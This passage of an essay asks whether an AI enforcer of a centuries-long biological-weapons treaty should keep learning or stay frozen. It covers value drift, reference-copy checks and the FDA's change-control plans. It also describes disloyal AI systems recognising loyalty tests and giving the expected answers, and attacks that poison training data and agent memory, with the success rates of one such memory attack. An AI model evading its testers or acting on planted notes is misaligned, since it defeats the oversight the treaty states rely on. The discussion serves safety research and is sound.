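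Suppose states had signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1726. Many physicians then blamed epidemics on miasma, bad air thought to rise from swamps and rotting matter, so the drafters might have banned "the deliberate spreading of bad air". An enforcer that later learned about germs would have to decide what the ban covered. It could conclude that the ban covered nothing, since miasma doesn't exist, or it could keep policing foul smells. It could also ban the release of germs into the air but not into wells, or ban the deliberate spreading of any disease.

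Mathematically, the old goal is a function *U* that gives a value to every state of the world as the old ontology describes it. To value a state *s* in the new ontology, the enforcer needs a translation φ from new descriptions to old ones, and then it can use

*U*′(*s*) = *U*(φ(*s*)).

*U* doesn't determine φ, because several translations may match in every case the drafters had in mind but differ in one they didn't, such as a vial of cholera.

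Most people would say the drafters wanted to ban the deliberate spreading of disease. But to reach that answer, the enforcer has to follow the purpose behind its goal instead of the goal's wording, and an enforcer whose values were drifting could describe its actions the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider shifting concepts an especially difficult source of drift, and say that what counts as drift depends on the goal.

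They suggest having one central body interpret the goal, while supervisors check that every other system intends to follow its rulings. When a case is unclear, the central body makes a judgment call and everyone follows it. This would stop the enforcer's office in one country from banning germs while its office in another still policed smells. It would also create a single point of failure, so they suggest having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

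Freezing the weights does not avoid the crisis. A judge whose weights were frozen in 1726, and who learned about germs from a briefing, would face the same choice of translations as a judge whose weights had changed. De Blanc's problem therefore gives us good reason to think that an enforcer's aims will have to change in some sense, but little reason to prefer changing the weights.

### A mistake that nobody notices

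In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one reader raised a more worrying possibility. In this scenario, a civilisation has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible, so it fills space with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure for the resources it uses. An AI then finds a convincing but wrong argument that a new design would be twice as efficient. The argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in this civilisation, so the other AI systems find it convincing too. The civilisation switches to the new design and ends up producing something other than pleasure, though its official goal stays the same.

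Suppose, in the treaty case, that every AI system involved tends to underestimate the probability of very rare events. A company could then persuade the enforcer that an engineered virus is too unlikely to escape to count as a danger. Independent reviewers would check the reasoning and agree. Nobody would have changed the enforcer's values, and it would honestly report that it was still upholding the ban.

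The reader considered locking in something more specific, such as one design of hedonium, but pointed out that the design might be flawed. An AI could also be misled about how to get as much of it as possible. It was also unclear how anyone could build a filter that blocks bad arguments if the people or machines building it share the flaw.

One author suggested halting philosophy as a fallback, but called this "unreasonably conservative" and thought it a bad idea. The reader doubted that philosophy could even be halted, because new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely, as programmable tissue certainly would.

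The author was more hopeful about civilisations that keep thinking. If many people and AI systems stay open-minded and work on a question for as long as it takes, they will probably get it right. This is the best argument for continued learning in the exchange, since a frozen system can't fix a flaw in its own reasoning. But the argument is only about reaching the truth eventually, and an enforcer that misjudges an engineered virus in the treaty's 90th year may not get the chance to correct itself.

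### Whether history is a guide, and what drift would cost

Historical evidence seems to support the people who expect change. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that states have mostly fallen or changed course for reasons that might not apply to an institution run by AI. Foreign powers invaded them, their rulers died, new technology favoured new values, or their own soldiers turned on them. AI systems need not die, and loyal ones would not join a coup. An institution that already dominated the world would face no serious foreign rival, and a new technology would be unlikely to help a weak group overthrow it.

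The economist Bryan Caplan gave a similar account of totalitarian states in a post for Econlib (2005). He argued that they last only if they can solve the problem of succession, but while freer countries exist, they have to expose potential successors to demoralising outside influences or fall behind. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helps with succession and any movement towards world government. An AI enforcer with enough power could help with succession and also move the world towards a single government.

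Death may not matter so much. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. And an enforcer that keeps learning does have successors, because each update of its weights replaces it with a slightly different system, which might see things differently, as a new ruler might. The reply from history is therefore stronger for a frozen enforcer than for one that learns. It also assumes that the enforcer is dominant enough to have no rivals, which the states in the treaty case may never agree to.

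A simpler reply is that if the states would be content with whatever the enforcer came to value, they had little reason to build one. They would be safer with human inspectors, whose values also change but whom they can dismiss. Some drift might also be much worse than none, because an enforcer whose values had changed might protect new weapons that an outdated one would only fail to notice.

The strength of this reply depends on how much the values drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a group might prefer an AI that shares most of its values to a long line of human successors who each inherit those values imperfectly. They also think it plausible that a good institution would resist all changes to its values except those that come about in a few ways its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The treaty states could adopt such a rule. The enforcer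 could keep learning biology, but only a vote of the states could change what it counts as a weapon. This would work only if someone could keep the enforcer's knowledge from altering its goals, and Hanson and Tomasik both doubt that anyone can do that reliably in a complex mind.

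## The view that it can learn if every update is checked

The states could let copies of the enforcer learn, and allow a changed copy to act only after the reference copy has examined it. The system doing the daily work can then be as up to date as the checks allow, and the states might not have to choose between an enforcer that never learns and one whose values may change.

William MacAskill describes a scheme of this kind in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present choices can affect the very long-term future. He imagines a dominant power, such as a country, a company or a world government, that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then either lets the AGI run the country or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI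 in disputes. It also stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places. As the working systems learn and their weights change, the power reloads a stored copy to check that they still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving its meaning to the Supreme Court.

The scheme could also work for a treaty between countries with no common ruler. Each country would need to verify that all the police and military AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty. This would require reading a network's goals from its weights, which nobody can yet do reliably. MacAskill thinks some treaties of this kind would probably benefit both sides by sparing them the damage of conflict, though he adds that they need not last forever. He describes the check in only a sentence or two, and *AGI and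 Lock-in*, which he credits for the argument, goes into much more detail.

### Supervision and loyalty tests

A system that starts afresh every morning can't spend ten years on a research problem, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests arranging systems in layers. The most experienced systems would do the work, while systems that have changed less would check that nothing catastrophic is under way. For example, an AI scientist might think about a subject for months, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new idea or design.

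These supervisors don't have to judge whether every action was the best one. A supervisor that knows little about protein chemistry can still notice that an inspector has ordered samples destroyed before anyone has tested them.

When a trusted system needs a new skill, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would experiment to find the smallest change that provides it, then test the changed system thoroughly. The treaty's enforcer might end up with a separate copy that had learned about fungal toxins and nothing else.

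It is hard to check that a system shares every value in a complicated treaty. If a central body interprets the treaty, supervisors can check two simpler things about each of the other systems: whether it can predict what the interpreters would decide in a given case, and whether it intends to act on their decision. The predictions are easy to check, because supervisors can compare them with the interpreters' answers. A system that intends to follow the interpreters also has a reason to ask them about any case it doesn't understand, whereas one that only shares most of their values might act without asking.

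Testers can find out what a system intends by watching what it does in simulated situations. It might see a colleague doing something suspicious that it ought to report, or have to make the crucial decision in a crisis. A disloyal system would try to work out whether the situation was real. But testers who are at least as capable as the system can spot any clue that would reveal the test, so they can design tests that leave it unsure. They can also recognise when an innocent-looking action would harm the institution.

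The testers could also drift, because they have to read much of what the tested system has read. If even a few of them are unaffected and report the drift, the institution can reset both the system and its testers to an earlier state.

Testing becomes harder when the institution wants to build an AI better than the ones testing it. The institution could give up on improving its AI, or it could make each new system only slightly stronger than its testers and have several testers with more computing power examine each of the new system's decisions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope the second approach would work, but don't claim that it would.

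The paper also acknowledges that testers can't produce every input in advance. Its examples include the prime factors of an enormous number and long series of events that would take too many resources to simulate. This is a serious gap for an enforcer that learns, because its first 200 years of work are such a series. Tools for reading the system's internal computations might help. For instance, a supervisor could watch only the parts that hold the system's goals and notice a change without being exposed to the argument that caused it. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough, but this is a forecast about tools that don't exist yet.

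### One update in the treaty's 150th year

Suppose that by the treaty's 150th year most laboratories have replaced their fermenters with desktop machines that make proteins without living cells. The enforcer, which is due for its annual update, still looks for fermenters and large purchases of growth medium, so it has begun to miss violations.

The treaty's staff start by collecting the year's inspection reports, shipping records and 40,000 scientific papers. They assume that most of it is honest and that it covers the laboratories that matter. The second assumption is doubtful because the enforcer chose which laboratories to inspect and may have overlooked the ones with the new machines.

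A filter then removes forgeries and anything that seems designed to change how the enforcer treats a particular company. This works only if poisoned documents look different from honest ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post about language models that learn on the job, points out that an attacker could show such a model harmful examples one at a time, which makes them much harder to detect than when a filter sees the whole dataset. An annual update makes detection easier because the filter can compare a year of documents and might detect that thirty papers on the same toxin share their wording.

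A copy of the enforcer, running on isolated machines, trains on the remaining data while the current version carries on with inspections. The staff assume the copy can learn about the desktop machines without losing its older knowledge or changing its goals, though later checks should catch some failures.

Next, the staff load the reference copy, brief it on the new machines and let it question the retrained copy. It might ask how the retrained copy would treat a vaccine maker that bought twenty of the machines, then go through 10,000 old cases on which the two should agree. This step works only if the reference copy was sound when the states stored it, understands the answers, and happens to ask about the kind of case in which the retrained copy would misbehave.

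If the new version passes, one region uses it for three months before the rest of the world does. The staff keep the previous weights so that they can roll back the update. A rollback restores the old weights exactly, but it doesn't bring back a shipment of toxin that the new version cleared in its second month. It also depends on somebody noticing the problem. If poisoned data got in during year 130 and nobody finds out until year 150, returning to the weights of year 129 also discards what the system learned from good data over those two decades. To recover that learning, the staff would need to have kept all the data so that they could retrain on whatever they still trusted.

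If a very reliable check screens every update, the updates themselves no longer need a risk as low as one in 30,000. Suppose that one update in a hundred would corrupt the enforcer's goals if released. About three such updates would be expected over the life of the treaty, and the enforcer's goals would still have a 99 per cent chance of staying intact if the check missed no more than about one bad update in 300. However, this calculation assumes that the misses are independent, and an attacker who found one kind of poison that passed the check would use it again.

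It also matters which version the staff compare the new one with. Suppose the original enforcer orders an inspection in 95 per cent of the test cases that deserve one, and an update passes if it lowers this figure by no more than 0.1 percentage points. If the staff compare each version with the one before it, 300 passing updates could bring the figure down to 65 per cent. If they always compare it with the original, no passing update can bring the figure below 94.9 per cent. This is the best reason to keep a copy of the original. But the comparison limits drift only on the cases in the test, and after 150 years many of those will involve outdated equipment, such as fermenters.

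### Smaller updates that people can read

An update is easier to check the less it can change and the more easily people can read what it changed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, argues that the risks of continual learning are much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable. Unbounded updates let a system drift arbitrarily far from the version that passed its tests.

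Written notes are the clearest example of a readable update. If the enforcer writes, "Desktop machines need no growth medium, so look for bulk orders of amino acids," an official can check the claim with a chemist and delete it if it's wrong. A filter can examine what the enforcer retained as well as the documents it read. People can't usually read changes to weights this way, though the post says some might be interpretable.

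Readable notes can still spread errors if many systems share them. One office's enforcer could write a mistaken rule into a common file in the morning, and every other office might be following it by evening. The post also warns that an AI system that keeps everything it has learned in text files can copy itself more easily, because it doesn't have to steal its own weights.

A backdoor might fit within a limit on how far the weights may move, and the limit might also prevent necessary learning. The post quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can invent one new field after another without human help, but thinks that if they can, they will have to keep updating their weights. He doesn't believe a model could hold centuries of unfamiliar science in its working text alone. If he's right, limits strict enough to keep the enforcer close to the original might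 leave it unable to understand the biology of the treaty's 250th year.

Another proposal is to repeat some of the original training after every update. Developers use character training to give a model stable values and consistent behavior. The post suggests they might add a little of it before each daily release, in a cycle much like the one Cursor uses to retrain its coding model. In the treaty case, the staff could follow each year's biology lessons with a short course on cases the drafters themselves decided.

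Repeated character training would pull every new version back towards the drafters' judgments, even if no test had detected that the version had drifted. It would be less useful against a backdoor if none of the drafters' cases contained the trigger. Somebody would also have to keep writing new cases as the old ones went out of date. The post expresses cautious optimism that character training will improve, but says it's unclear whether methods that let a system keep learning skills will work as well for teaching it values.

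Even with small updates and regular character training, the states would learn less from tests before release than developers learn from testing today's models. Developers can now put a model through thousands of scenarios before anyone uses it. But a system that has worked for months has memories in which one event led to another, and testers would struggle to imitate these convincingly. They could instead test the system at intervals during use, which, according to the post, would probably take a lot of resources. The states could presumably examine a single enforcer every year, but a company with a million assistants that each learn separately might not be able to test them all.

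### How the law treats systems that change

Medical regulators already deal with a small version of this problem. A program that looks for tumours in scans may improve if its maker retrains it on new scans, but the regulator approved the old version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek approval for certain changes in advance by submitting a plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) explains that the plan should include the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

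A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan exactly can release the changes it covers without applying again. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a plan can cover automatic updates, including ones that differ between hospitals or patients, but that changes outside the plan still require a new submission. In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA suggests limits on automatic updates and asks for test data that was not used in training, generally from several sites that did not supply the training data. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may face seizure of the device or an injunction.

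FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, describes a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to make the system faster, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. If the manufacturer makes the system 20 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy, it may release the new version without asking the FDA. If it then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan didn't mention doses.

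The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each changed version with the device as it was before any of the planned changes, and to consider the combined effect of all the changes. A reference copy would protect the treaty states against gradual drift in the same way. But if the FDA clears a changed device in a new application, it can then judge other devices against that one. The treaty states could similarly vote every fifty years or so on whether to replace the reference copy with a newer version. Replacing it would give them a better-informed checker but would risk making any undetected corruption permanent.

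The plans are encouraging for checked learning, but a program's judgement about a tumour is much easier to check than one about a treaty. A biopsy can usually settle whether the program was right, and the FDA's reviewers keep up with medicine, while a reference copy contains only what it had learned when the states stored it. The practice is also new. When the FDA issued the guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked". The current edition of the guidance dates from August 2025. A year later, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported more than 500 responses.

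The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. An enforcer that learns mainly from the laboratories it already suspects would be a clear example of such a loop. Article 15 also calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

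The Act originally scheduled most of these duties to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

General-purpose AI is harder to regulate in this way because nobody can list all its uses in advance. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of a model that passes an audit for help with biological weapons, then slowly gains dangerous abilities while working in a drug company's laboratory. Wilf-Townsend expects that continual learning would create pressure for constant monitoring and for rules about how developers let their models change. Responsibility for harm would also be harder to assign, since a user who knows far less about the model than its developer might wear down a safeguard without meaning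 to. The treaty states would be wise to agree before signing on who is responsible if one member's false reports corrupt the enforcer.

### A checker that has fallen behind

The states trust the reference copy because it hasn't changed since they stored it, but for the same reason it has no information about the desktop machines. Suppose the retrained enforcer now ignores large purchases of growth medium. It may have learned, correctly, that hardly anyone uses fermenters any more. Or a manufacturer with a secret fermenter may have planted papers to teach it that. The reference copy would detect the same change in behaviour either way, and it couldn't determine which explanation was right.

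If the reference copy rejects every update it doesn't understand, few useful updates will pass, and the enforcer will fall behind almost as if its own weights were frozen. If the reference copy relies on the retrained system's explanations, the check will provide very little protection. Several independent briefings would help it judge the updates only if the published science was reported honestly.

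Last year's version of the enforcer would be a better-informed checker, since it has already learned something about the machines. But it may have been corrupted itself, and relying on it brings back the problem of small changes that add up. The states could divide the work, with last year's version checking the biology and the original checking whether the new version still has the goal of stopping biological weapons. This seems the most promising arrangement, but it works only if each question can be answered without the other. Suppose a company develops a protein that keeps soldiers awake for a week and leaves some of them permanently ill. Whether it counts as a weapon depends on both what it does to the body and what the drafters wanted to prevent, so a checker trained to assess only one of these could easily misjudge it.

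Values can also change in ways that old cases don't reveal. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses value systematization, AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for coming to treat earlier values as examples of a simpler, broader one. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians. An enforcer might come to treat the ban on biological weapons as just one case of a duty to prevent mass death, and begin to block shipments for nuclear power stations. It could still pass all 10,000 of the old cases, because it would still forbid everything the treaty forbids. The post points out that some changes of this kind are moral progress and others would be appalling. In the treaty case, the states never asked for a general guardian against mass death, so the reference copy should object to the change, provided that its checks cover power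 stations.

The gap in ability between the enforcer and the reference copy would grow too. Smugglers will use the best AI they can get, so the enforcer has to improve, and by the 150th year it may be far more capable than the reference copy. It could then recognise a test that the reference copy had rated as realistic, and give the expected answers. A series of slightly stronger systems, each tested by many of its predecessors, might keep the gap small at each step, but the original would no longer be doing the checking. If the states want the original to keep the final say, the checks will depend heavily on how much a model with 150-year-old weights can learn from a briefing.

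## Can a frozen model stay competent by reading instead of learning?

A frozen enforcer can't absorb two centuries of new biology into its weights, but it can look things up. If that keeps it competent, the states lose little by freezing it. But if some kinds of change require updating its weights, an enforcer that only reads will get worse at its job, and the states will have to let it learn and accept the risks.

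Nobody has run a model for a century. The evidence comes from language models tested on events after their training data ends and from malware detectors, and the longest dataset covers twelve years.

### How quickly a frozen model goes out of date

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model on equal amounts of news. One copy's training data ended in September 2017, while the other's also included articles from 2018 and 2019. Both copies then predicted other articles from those two years, word by word. The researchers scored them by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

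On the largest collection of news, the outdated copy scored 21.3 and the up-to-date copy 18.4, a gap of 16 per cent. The gap was 6 per cent on a smaller news collection and 8 per cent on scientific abstracts, and in all three collections it widened as the texts got more recent. A model 60 per cent larger went out of date just as fast.

The outdated copy had particular trouble with words that were new or newly common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. Reading such a word once helped the model predict it again, but only while the first use remained in its context. The model's perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first use was still in context and above 2,700 if it had dropped out.

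Predicting the next word is different from being competent. Lazaridou and colleagues also gave models news stories from 2009 and asked questions about them. A model trained on news up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained up to the end of 2009. But when models had to name government officials from memory, accuracy dropped substantially as their training data got older.

Results on a later benchmark, Daily Oracle, were less encouraging about reading. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) generated 31,510 questions from daily news published from 2020 to 2024 and asked models to predict how each event would turn out. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7 to 50.7 per cent on yes-or-no questions, which is about chance, and from 58.3 to 51.7 per cent on questions with four options. Giving models recent articles often helped, but accuracy still declined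 over time. Giving them the article that contained the answer raised accuracy to around 90 per cent, but most models still did worse on later events.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the models had an outdated internal picture of the world and needed more training. Memory could also explain some of the decline, because a model could add what it remembered to what the article said only for events before its training data ended. Its scores would then fall on later events even if it read equally well throughout.

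### What reading restores

Newer models with web search do much better. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on the same day's BBC News (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Accuracy was 89 to 97 per cent with search on. In a comparison with search off, it was 51 to 61 per cent, where guessing would give 20. Over 70 per cent of errors came from failing to find the right source, and a chatbot that found it almost always answered correctly. The multiple-choice format inflated the scores somewhat, since they fell by 16 to 17 per cent on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

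This task is harder for an enforcer, because its weights will often contain an old answer that competes with the new one. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested this in *Retrieved but Not Read* with 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, including footballers' clubs and the contents of drug labels. One model got 23 per cent of the open questions right without search, while that model and six other configurations got 86 to 95 per cent right with it.

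Some of the remaining errors came from models answering without opening the pages they found. In August 2026 the researchers asked a model whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on the company's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Across all the models, answers based only on search snippets were out of date 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model had opened a page and cited it.

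Other errors persisted even when the model was given the right page. On 50 claims about sport, one mid-sized model accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, but never when the researchers put the page in its prompt. With the page in its prompt, a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still made 8 errors in 49, down from 16. Walters and colleagues examined its internal computation and found that, in the failed cases, the new club ranked ahead of the old one for part of the computation, but the old club, which was stored in the model's weights, overtook it in the final layers.

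The larger models almost never made this mistake, so it may be a weakness of small models rather than of reading. But a footballer's transfer contradicts only one fact stored in the weights. If the enforcer's training taught it in many different ways that weapons plants buy growth medium, a single report that they no longer do might not change where it looks.

According to the big world hypothesis, something in a small agent has to keep changing. Current evidence suggests that, for facts that someone has written down and the agent can find, most of the changes can be made in the notes it reads rather than in its weights.

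### When the change comes from opponents

News goes out of date without anyone wanting the model to fail, but the makers of malicious software, or malware, try to get past detectors. A typical detector learns from apps that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then classifies new ones.

Early results made malware detectors look much better than they were. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined three detectors using 129,000 Android apps spanning over three years. It found that published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 were often inflated, partly because researchers had trained the detectors on apps newer than the ones in the test.

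Malware detectors' accuracy drops sharply when they are tested on apps newer than their training data. In *Moirae* (2026), researchers trained detectors on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 and tested them on apps from each of the next five years. One detector, CL-Malware, was 92.5 per cent accurate on apps from 2017 but only 61.5 per cent accurate on those from 2021. *McNdroid* (2026), whose data span twelve years, also reports that detection gets less reliable as malware evolves.

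*DRMD* (2025) explains that harmless apps change because developers add features, while malware changes to look more like harmless apps. *ADAPT* (2025) makes a related distinction between two kinds of drift. In virtual drift, the distribution *p*(*x*) of app features *x* changes, but the same features still indicate the same label *y* (harmful or harmless). In real drift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same features now indicate a different label.

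Both kinds of drift could trouble the treaty's enforcer. When laboratories replace fermenters with desktop machines, the enforcer sees many purchases of a kind that used to be rare, which is mostly virtual drift. When smugglers learn to order exactly what a vaccine maker orders, such an order is no longer reassuring, which is real drift. Reading a good report on desktop machines might solve the first problem, but reading would do little about the second unless somebody had already discovered the smugglers' trick and written it down.

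Opponents also use detectors to practice evading them. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools and revise the code until nothing flags it. The attackers of the Go program KataGo used the same method in the laboratory, but malware developers use it in their ordinary work.

The yearly scores don't show how much of the decline was due to malware writers trying to evade detection. Android changed a great deal between 2017 and 2021, and malware would have changed with it anyway. It would help to score an old detector separately on new malware and on new harmless apps, whose makers have no reason to fool it.

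Updating the weights didn't solve the problem either. *MARD* (2026) reports that CL-Malware, repeatedly retrained on newly labelled apps, scored about 90 per cent until 2019, then fell to 71 per cent by 2021. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, also found that detectors may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. Part of the difficulty is that people have to supply the labels. *DRMD* cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store, while an average company could review about 80 by hand. Treaty inspectors would have the same trouble, since each label might require a visit.

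Systems built on language models held up better. One of them, Moirae, classifies an app by what it does when it runs, with no special training on malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 per cent in all five years. This could mean that a general understanding of what attackers want goes out of date more slowly than a list of learned warning signs, which would help a frozen enforcer stay competent. But the language model inside Moirae was probably trained on text written after 2021, so its training data may have covered the test years.

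### Which changes need new weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares the two routes directly. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on three kinds of change, and tested both it and a larger related model on a fourth. They compared eight methods of adapting.

Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, leave the model's weights unchanged and rewrite its written instructions after each stage. Of the four that change the weights, the simplest trains on correct answers, self-distillation does the same while pulling the model towards its own earlier behaviour, and the other two use rewards or preferences. The remaining two methods compress new material into a small add-on or into temporary changes that vanish after each input.

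| What changed | The test | Rewriting the instructions | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Using software tools, then finance, then biology | GEPA gained quickly in finance, then lost nearly all of it after biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting level in all three |
| Individual facts | Wikipedia edits over about ten weeks | GEPA learned the most new facts but lost some old ones | Reward training gained up to 6 points; self-distillation damaged old facts |
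| A slow, noisy trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015–2020 | Got worse at predicting future years | Self-distillation rose to about 62 per cent on future years; reward training got worse |
| The results of the model's own actions | Chains of tasks in an email program | A larger model rose from 32 to 47 per cent on three-step chains | The small model rose from 0 to 40 per cent on three-step chains |

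No method did well at everything. The researchers conclude that rewriting instructions is not enough in most of these situations and that some changes require actual learning.

That conclusion is less damaging to a frozen enforcer than it sounds, mainly because the study didn't test a searchable archive. GEPA and ACE have to fit everything they carry forward into one set of instructions, so a new lesson can push out an old one. When Walters and colleagues let the same model, Qwen3-8B, search for what it needed, it answered 86 per cent of questions about changed facts correctly. The best score on changed facts in the July study was 0.24 out of 1. The questions and scoring were too different for a direct comparison, but a gap that large suggests that searching is a better way to keep up with facts than rewriting instructions or retraining.

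The Wikipedia result also depended on messy data, since many of the edits changed formatting rather than adding facts. When the researchers removed these edits and scored partly correct answers more generously, self-distillation no longer damaged the model's knowledge of old facts, but the model hardly learned the new ones.

The share-price test is the best argument for changing the weights. No single company report states which phrases tend to come before a fall in the share price, so a model can't look the answer up. It has to find a weak pattern across thousands of reports. An enforcer might face a similar problem if the only sign of a weapons programme were a slight change in the mix of goods that a country's laboratories ordered over ten years.

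Even these results are uncertain. Each year's test used 50 reports, so a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points. One of the compression methods, which keeps the main weights frozen and loads a small trained memory beside them, also scored between 55 and 58 per cent on both past and future years. A frozen enforcer could also run ordinary statistical software on the shipping records and read the results. The software would then do the learning, and smugglers could try to corrupt its data instead.

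A newer experiment found a larger benefit from reading. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a slightly larger model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing one code library or repairing queries to one financial database. Each setting had quirks that a model could learn from earlier tasks. With frozen weights and no record of earlier tasks, the model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. Using rewards to update the weights after each task raised this to 37.0 per cent. Letting the frozen model reread its earlier attempts instead raised it to 49.4 per cent, and combining rereading with weight updates raised it to 51.6 per cent.

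In the setting with the most tasks, rereading and weight updates did about equally well. Rereading's advantage might therefore shrink over a longer run, but one setting with 44 tasks is weak evidence for that.

As the model reread a growing file of old database repairs, it also became more likely to submit an answer without querying the database first. Adding weight updates restored much of the checking. An enforcer that rereads a long file of innocent laboratories could likewise clear the next one without inspecting it, because the last five hundred were innocent.

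Training facts into a model's weights also causes problems. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained twenty facts into a model one after another. With one training method, some facts became completely unusable, and 69 per cent of the model's wrong answers about them contained material from a fact it had learned later. When the researchers trained the model on more varied examples and then put the facts back in the prompt as plain text, it correctly answered 77 per cent of questions that required it to apply or combine them.

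### Does reading shut the attacker out?

Freezing the weights protects them from poisoned documents, but the enforcer still acts on what it reads and may keep some of that text for decades.

After a conversation, a common kind of external memory system writes short notes on what seems worth keeping and stores them. When a new question comes in, the system retrieves the notes closest in meaning and adds them to the text the model reads. A false note can therefore affect every decision for which the system retrieves it, even though the model's weights are exactly as the states left them.

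*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily an outsider could plant such a note. The attacker had no access to the database and could only talk to the agent or leave text where the agent would read it. Like a backdoor, the false note stayed unused until a later question contained its trigger. With one false note among 2,000 genuine ones, the attack succeeded between 77 and 95 per cent of the time across three widely used memory systems and three kinds of agent. Ordinary questions got nearly the same answers as before, so users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

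The defences were disappointing. At its strictest setting, a filter that discarded odd-sounding notes cut the attack's success rate to 40 per cent, but it also discarded so many genuine notes that accuracy on honest questions fell to 71 per cent, from 86 per cent at the loosest setting. Having another model reword every note and question left the success rate between 77 and 89 per cent. The false note also survived forty rounds of honest conversation, during which the system merged, updated and deleted memories.

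Against an agent people already use, the attack succeeded between 12 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the underlying model. The rate was lowest with Claude Opus 4.6, which refused to store most of the false notes. When a separate program decided what to store and Claude only used the notes, the rate rose to 88 per cent. Wang and colleagues infer that a well-trained model is better at keeping bad material out of memory than at ignoring it later. The enforcer should therefore probably screen its own notes, though this would only slow a patient attacker. At 12 per cent per attempt, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

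Somebody can also mislead a model that relies on reading by putting a false assumption in a question, without planting anything in its memory. When Suzgun and colleagues added small false assumptions to their news questions, chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 per cent dropped to between 19 and 70 per cent. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the invented fact 64 per cent of the time. The enforcer might make the same mistake if a company asked it to confirm the terms of an exemption the company had never received.

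### Deleting a note and repairing a network

An attacker can still plant false notes for a model that reads instead of learning, but the damage is easier to undo, because the treaty's staff can read the notes and delete a false one without losing the rest. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that an edit to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that once experience has spread across the weights, it is hard to tell how far its influence reaches or where it came from.

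If the enforcer stored 200 notes a day, it would add 73,000 a year. One official could read them all, since reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would cover 120,000. But the official might read the false note and not notice the error. "Harwell Biologics passed a full inspection in 2171" looks the same whether or not the inspection took place, and only the inspection records could show whether it did.

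Deleting the note may not be enough, either. If the enforcer relied on it to skip a visit in 2175, and then wrote that the company had a clean record for the decade, that second note would remain after the first was deleted. A full reset would remove both notes, but it would also erase the rest of the casework. To remove only the affected notes, the staff would need a log of which notes the enforcer had read each time it wrote a new one. Such a log is easy to keep for text, but nobody can yet produce anything comparable for weights, because each update blends thousands of documents into the same numbers.

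### From years to centuries

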